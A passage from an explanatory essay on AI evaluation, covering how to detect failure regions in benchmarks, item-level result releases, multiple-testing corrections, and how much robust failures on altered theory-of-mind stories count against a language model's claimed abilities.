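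The statistic l<sub>z</sub> also cannot reveal a pattern in System H's failures if all the items in its benchmark have the same difficulty. The weights are then equal and the residuals add up to zero at the estimated ability, so l<sub>z</sub> is exactly 0 whichever items H fails. The statistic detects when a system fails easier items while passing harder ones. To find a failure region among equally difficult items, testers need group residuals, and they have to think of grouping the addition problems by their carries.

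### What 100 straight successes rule out

Suppose a system passes a test without a single error. If it fails on a share f of all the items it could meet, and the testers draw n items at random, its chance of passing them all is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. The largest f that still gives this at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper limit:

(1 − f)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

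| Successes in a row | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure share not ruled out | 26% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

A system that succeeds on 100 items in a row could still fail on about 3% of items. System H has only a 0.6% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row.

This calculation holds only if the testers sample items from the same distribution that will arise in use. If long carries occur in 5% of a user's sums but only 0.5% of the benchmark's, H has a 61% chance of passing 100 benchmark items without an error. If the benchmark has no long carries, H will pass even a million items. Running one item 100 times tests only that item. Even a representative sample of everyone's sums would give the wrong limit for an accountant who works mainly with long carries.

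For small, well-defined problems, testers can check every case instead of sampling. Sato defines a zero-error horizon as the largest size up to which a system solves every possible problem. GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication was 126, meaning it got all 15,876 products of numbers from 1 to 126 right and at least one product involving 127 wrong. If 127 × 82 were the only error among products of numbers from 1 to 127, a random test of 1,000 of them would have only a 6% chance of including it.

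Exhaustive tests can also distinguish systems with the same average score. Two Qwen models both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but the larger had a zero-error horizon of 42 and the smaller one of 33. But the horizon depends on the wording of the prompt. With one of the five prompts that Sato tried, the smaller model's horizon was 46 and the larger one's was 40. Most real tasks can't be tested exhaustively, because nobody can list all the possible items.

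### Publishing results item by item

Outsiders can look for failure regions only if they have the results for each item. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish these results along with each item's properties, and break down performance by any property likely to affect it. They also want benchmarks to vary those properties systematically. In one of their examples, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at detecting breast cancer, but it missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the averages might replace its radiologists, unaware of this reason to use both them and the system.

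*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented OpenEval, an archive of item-level results in a common format. The archive began with 10 million responses to 155,000 items. The current version of the paper reports over 10.7 million responses to more than 160,000 items, from 444 language models.

One of its analyses covers puzzles in which a system must deduce which animal another animal fears. The puzzles fell into three clusters according to which models solved them, and the clusters closely matched the answers. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Success evidently depended partly on a model's tendency to name a particular animal, perhaps because wolves are frightening in most stories. Neither an average nor a breakdown by difficulty would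 have shown this.

Item-level results also show that a model's rank predicts little about which items it solves. In a sample of five items from *Geometric Parrots* (2026), each of the two hardest was solved by only one of ten models, a different one in each case, and neither model was among the leaders.

There seems to be no published count of how many AI developers now release such data. Burnell and colleagues cite a finding that only 4% of papers at top AI conferences fully reported their results, but that analysis dates from 2018. Jiang and colleagues still describe releasing such data as rare. Much of the available data comes from public projects such as HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many teams that submit to SWE-bench Verified also have public files showing which items their systems solved.

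One objection is that published items and answers may end up in the training data of later systems, which would then score well without having the ability. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers who know the items can filter them out more easily. This helps only if developers want to filter them out. Jiang and colleagues also suggest measures such as keeping some items secret, restricting access and delaying publication. These are stronger safeguards, but they keep some outsiders from checking the results.

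Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy can be a good reason not to publish, for instance when the items are patients' records. Even then, testers could sometimes publish each result with a few properties of the item instead of its text. Most of the work is in preparing the data, since testers have already run the systems. Labelling the properties of thousands of items used to be slow, but a language model can now do much of it, as GPT-4o did for ADeLe.

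### False regions

The more groups of items testers check, the more likely they are to find one with a high error rate by chance. If a system's errors are random and testers check 41 unrelated properties of the items, each at the usual 5% significance level, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one statistically significant failure region.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a safeguard against this. They split the items into halves. In the first half, they compared the error rates of items with and without each property, then shuffled the labels to see how large a difference chance alone could produce. A property that passed this check also had to show a difference of at least ten points, in the same direction, in the second half.

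In the first test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in a set of linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. Half the questions needed a long chain of lookups, and these produced 52 of the 58 errors. Their error rate was 65%, compared with 7.5% for the others. The researchers had designed the questions so that the method would confirm this region of frequent errors, and it did. It confirmed no such region in samples from two public benchmarks, where they checked 7 and 41 properties.

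The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, an older, standard correction for testing many properties at once, produced fewer false alarms than the method of Repantis and colleagues. Like their method, it found the long chains and nothing on the public benchmarks. When they shuffled the errors on the benchmark with 41 properties, so that any region found had to be false, their method still confirmed at least one region 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same check on the second half.

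These precautions can also make the method miss real regions. In simulations with samples of the same sizes, the new method confirmed true differences of 5 to 15 percentage points in less than 10% of runs. It reached an 80% detection rate only when the difference was about 36 to 47 points, depending on the sample. Small regions are especially hard to detect. A random sample of 160 sums would include about eight of the long-carry sums that H always gets wrong, and Repantis and colleagues excluded one property from their analysis because only nine questions lacked it. Testers who suspect that carries cause the errors would do better to write a few hundred sums with long carries, as McCoy and colleagues did with their sentences.

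## One robust failure against many successes

Some researchers think a small failure region can outweigh all the successes outside it. Ullman (2023) gave the best-known argument for this view in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Earlier in 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 passed standard tests of this ability about as well as nine-year-old children.

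Kosinski used two kinds of story. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so after reading the label she should believe that the bag contains chocolate. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. John should still think that the cat is in the basket. GPT-3.5 gave these answers probabilities of 99% and 98%.

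Ullman then changed the stories so that the old answers became wrong.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% |
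| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

GPT-3.5 answered at least one question about these stories correctly. When the bag was transparent and the question was what Sam loves eating, it gave 58% probability to popcorn, the right answer. Ullman had first reported an error here too, but he traced it to an accidental double space in his prompt. The extra space had apparently reversed the answer.

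### Why one failure might count for more

Ullman uses an example to answer the objection that a few odd failures shouldn't outweigh a good average. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is over 99%, but we shouldn't conclude that it has learned to multiply, because it may have memorised a table of small products.

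A machine with a table and a machine that can multiply would both get the small products right, so only the failure helps to decide between these explanations. The argument therefore works only if a rival explanation accounts for the successes and anyone with the ability would almost certainly pass the item that the system failed. The second condition is doubtful even for 213 × 261, which many people who can multiply would get wrong if they worked it out in their heads.

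The same doubt applies to the stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave 757 people alterations like Ullman's, and they failed half of them. People also make errors about beliefs in simpler stories. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which adults who knew where an object was overestimated the chance that a character with a false belief would look there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against "anthropocentric bias", which includes holding language models to standards that people would not meet either.

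Ullman has since accepted part of this reply. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) say that altered items are more complex, and that someone might fail one because they don't know what "transparent" means, which would reveal little about theory of mind. But the paper also points out that language models did significantly worse than people on these items, so the human errors don't fully explain away the models' failures.

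### What the transparent container adds

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which GPT-4 went wrong. In one of their 14 stories, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They added a few words at a time and ran each version of each story 20 times.

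| What the story says | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |

Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4's score of 20% shows that it was systematically following the label. Explaining transparency made no difference. Stating that Anna recognised the contents helped most, which suggests that GPT-4 had not inferred from her looking at them that she knew what they were.

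It is hard to say whether this step is an added demand or part of theory of mind. Pi and colleagues think it is arguably a crucial part, because it concerns how people come to have beliefs. They also think their results support the reply that altered items can add demands that hide an ability. But a model told that Anna recognises the ice cream has almost been told what she believes. The 90% may therefore be high because the easier version no longer tests much of the ability.

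### Results from later systems

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote a new story for each of Ullman's eight alterations, since later language models might have seen the originals in training. They report results on seven of these stories for GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which reason before answering. Claude got full marks on five of the seven, including the transparent container with a false label. When its reasoning was switched off, it lost marks on four of those five.

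No system got full marks on the other two. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. De Haan and colleagues count "on the chest" as wrong because Adu would see the flower when he came in, and they suggest that the systems failed because they could not picture the scene. But their story leaves out a sentence from Ullman's version in which the returning character looks around the room, and it says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. "On the chest" is a reasonable answer for the moment he walks in, so these failures are weak evidence against the systems.

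Other tests still find weaknesses. *CoMMET* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on simple theory-of-mind tasks and a marked decline on harder ones, especially those about why a character did something. In a 2025 study by Sclar and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on stories found by searching for ones that would cause errors. A low score on such stories shows that failures exist but is weak evidence of how common they are.

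A system can also pass altered items without having the ability they are meant to test. Hu and colleagues imagine a machine that adds the correct product to its multiplication table after each wrong answer. It improves with every test without learning to multiply, and a developer who trains a language model on published failures may produce the same effect. Hu and colleagues conclude that testers should say whether they want a system to match people's answers or the way people reach them. An average over a fair sample of items is a sensible measure if only the answers matter, but a single failure matters more if testers want to know how the system reached its answers.

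*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines this more directly, inside the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It studies attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers copied the output of single heads from one story into another and measured how the model's answer changed. Some heads responded when a character's belief no longer matched the world. Largely the same heads responded to an outdated photograph and to a Python variable that kept its old value after the original changed.

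The model's method also works on computer code, so memorised stories are unlikely to explain all of its success. This also means that the method is not specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has some machinery for beliefs alone, and whether fragility on altered items separates language models from people.

### Potemkin understanding

Teachers routinely draw general conclusions from a few answers. A student who can define a haiku, a short poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, probably understands what one is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference works for people and may not work for AI. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and write haikus with the same mistake.

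They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant example valid or invalid. The correct one is f*, and F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in F<sub>h</sub> and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets the keystone right must therefore understand the concept. A language model has potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right but f ≠ f*. (The name comes from the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great.)

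The restriction to F<sub>h</sub> is essential. Suppose a concept has only 20 relevant yes-or-no questions, and a system has answered ten correctly. If the system could have any interpretation, 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 patterns of answers to the other ten would remain possible, and only one of them is completely right. If it could have only the handful of interpretations that people have, the first ten answers might leave just the correct one. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that explanations and correct predictions indicate understanding because people find it hard to produce them consistently without it.

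Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce its own and edit others. They report failure rates of 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The classification rate is scaled so that guessing scores 1, which means the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples.

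These rates are high, but they don't establish that the models had settled misunderstandings, because random errors could produce the same rates. A second test addressed this by asking each model to judge examples it had produced itself. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall, with rates from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. The study also didn't measure how people compare. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one.

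Even so, the framework shows that the reply "people fail altered items too" assumes failures have the same likely causes in models as in people. A person who passes 99 ordinary items and fails the next has probably slipped or met an unusually hard question, because other explanations are rare in people. Testers have to take those other explanations more seriously with a language model.

### Three explanations of one failure

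Suppose a system passes 99 items and fails one that looks easy. It may have high ability and have slipped at random, which an item response model can represent with a slip parameter. It may have lower ability than its score suggests and have been lucky on the other items. Or it may have high ability but a local deficit that affects a small group of items, including this one.

We can compare these explanations using invented numbers. The system that slips fails any item 1% of the time. The system with lower ability fails ordinary items 10% of the time and this easier one 5% of the time. The system with a local deficit fails 95% of the time inside a region that covers 1% of items, and never fails outside it. Nobody knows beforehand where the region is, so this system's chance of failing any particular item is 1% × 95% = 0.95%.

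| | Random slips | Lower ability | Local deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing each of the other 99 items | 99% | 90% | 99.05% |
| Chance of failing the easy item | 1% | 5% | 0.95% |
| Chance of the whole result | 0.37% | 0.00015% | 0.37% |
| Chance of then failing the same item 20 more times | 10<sup>−40</sup> | 10<sup>−26</sup> | 36% |

The 99 successes are strong evidence against lower ability, because the whole result is about 2,500 times less likely under that explanation than under either of the others. But the single failure hardly helps distinguish random slips from a local deficit, so someone who thought slips were ten times more likely than a local deficit before the test should still think so afterwards.

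Now suppose the testers run the failed item 20 more times, four times in each of five wordings, and the system fails every time. This nearly rules out independent slips. The exact probabilities in the last row depend on the invented numbers, but even a system that failed the item half the time would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of failing all 20 runs.

Lower ability can't explain the 20 failures either. A system must fail an item about 86% of the time to have even a 5% chance of failing it 20 times in a row. Under the Rasch model, a system that failed an easy item this often would pass harder ones less than 14% of the time, so it could not have passed the other 99. Of the three explanations, only the local deficit fits both the successes and the repeated failures.

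A few more failures can outweigh even a strong prior opinion. Each one multiplies the odds of a local deficit over a slip by 95, the ratio of 95% to 1%. Someone who initially thought a slip was a million times more likely would favour the deficit after four more failures. But if the system passed all 20 further runs, a slip would be a much better explanation.

A single failure is stronger evidence of a local deficit if the testers predicted it. If they had named the region in advance, this failure would have had a 95% chance under a local deficit instead of 0.95%, and it alone would favour a local deficit over slips by 95 to 1. Ullman did specifically suspect that GPT-3.5 was following the label or the familiar plot, but he doesn't say how many alterations it passed. If testers tried many alterations and reported only the failures, each failure would be less surprising, though they can correct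 for this by running new versions of the failed item.

### What repetition leaves open

Twenty failures in a row show that something about the item reliably defeats the system, but not what it is. A wrong answer key would produce the same result. If faulty items are as common as items in failure regions, a wrong key and a failure region remain equally likely explanations after any number of runs. The system may also not be trying to do the task, or it may lack something else the item requires.

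Strachan and colleagues found a good example in their test of faux pas, or social blunders. In one story, Lisa calls her friend Jill's curtains horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 correctly said that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, they usually replied that the story didn't say. When the researchers asked instead whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, because it had made the inference earlier but had been too cautious to commit to it.

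LLaMA2-70B's success on the same test was misleading. It scored better than people, but further tests suggested that it tended to answer that characters were ignorant whether or not they were. That answer was correct on every original item, because the speaker was always ignorant.

An added demand changes how strongly a robust failure supports Ullman's conclusion. Suppose a system succeeds on ordinary items either because it has the ability or because it relies on a shortcut that works just as well on those items. Suppose also that a system with the shortcut robustly fails the altered item 95% of the time. The table shows how likely the shortcut is after such a failure.

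| Chance of a shortcut before the altered item | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the item defeats 1% of systems with the ability | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| If it defeats half of them | 17% | 66% | 94% |

In the first row, the failure is persuasive even to someone who was fairly sure that the system had the ability. The second row is closer to what we should expect if these alterations make able systems fail as often as they made people fail. In that row, the failure raises a sceptic's confidence that the system lacks the ability only from 90% to 94%, so his conclusion rests mostly on his initial belief.

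Ullman recommends beginning as a sceptic, because people readily see minds where there are none. Researchers who study animals have a similar rule, Morgan's Canon, which is to prefer explanations that involve simpler mental faculties. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues accept that this rule may lack justification. They recommend that researchers rule out alternative explanations one by one and build a case from different kinds of evidence, as those who study animals and children do. In the example above, testers could do this by giving the altered item to people and by removing the added demand, as Pi and colleagues tried to do.

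### Withdrawing or narrowing the claim

Once testers know that a failure is robust and reflects a limit in the ability itself, they can either withdraw or narrow the claim that the system has the ability. The choice depends on whether the remaining successes still amount to what people mean by the word for that ability.

GPT-5.2 got every smaller product right before failing on 127 × 82, but it would be odd to conclude that it can't multiply. A machine that knows only the products up to 9 × 9 also succeeds up to a limit, but multiplying requires the ability to work out products one hasn't memorised, which this machine lacks. The machine's failure on 213 × 261 therefore refutes the claim that it can multiply, but not the claim that it knows its tables.

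Running the failed item again can't show whether a system has a way of multiplying with a gap in it or only a memorised table of products. Testers have to try similar items. If the system fails 213 × 261 but gets 212 × 261, 213 × 262 and most similar products right, it has some way of multiplying, with a gap. If it fails all of them, a memorised table becomes a much better explanation.

Results on neighbouring questions also help interpret the system described at the start, which solves thousands of long sums but always gets one short sum, say 7 + 5, wrong. Adding 17 and 25 column by column requires adding 7 and 5. If the system gets 17 + 25 and hundreds of similar sums right, it can evidently either handle 7 + 5 as a step or add without it. The failure is then specific to the short question, and the claim that the system can add needs only a small exception. If it gets every sum with a 7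 above a 5 wrong, the exception is much larger, and it becomes a matter of judgement whether its method still counts as adding.

How much a failure counts against an ability depends more on how central the failed cases are to the meaning of the word than on how common they are. Few stories involve people who mislabel their own bags, but knowing that someone who has just filled a bag with popcorn will believe it contains popcorn is among the most basic parts of theory of mind. The story requires no special knowledge of physics. GPT-3.5's failure on it and its similar failures on the other alterations are good evidence against the claim that it could work out what people believe, but not against the narrower claim that it could answer standard false-belief stories.

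The evidence on the reasoning systems that de Haan and colleagues tested supports at most a narrower claim. All four systems got at least partial credit on both questions about a person who had filled and labelled the box himself. They did worst on two stories that depend on what a character sees on entering a room, and the official answers for those stories are open to dispute.

A narrower claim is useful only if someone can describe the exception. Until then, users have to treat the failures as ordinary unreliability and rely on the success rate.

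The purpose of the claim also affects which failures count. Hu and colleagues want scientific tests to isolate theory of mind, so a failure caused by transparency should not count as evidence against that ability. But they accept that a system that could cause emotional or physical harm may need to pass under the strictest conditions, however complex the situation. For example, a care home that wants a robot to know what its residents can see has no reason to excuse an error because a cupboard had a glass door.
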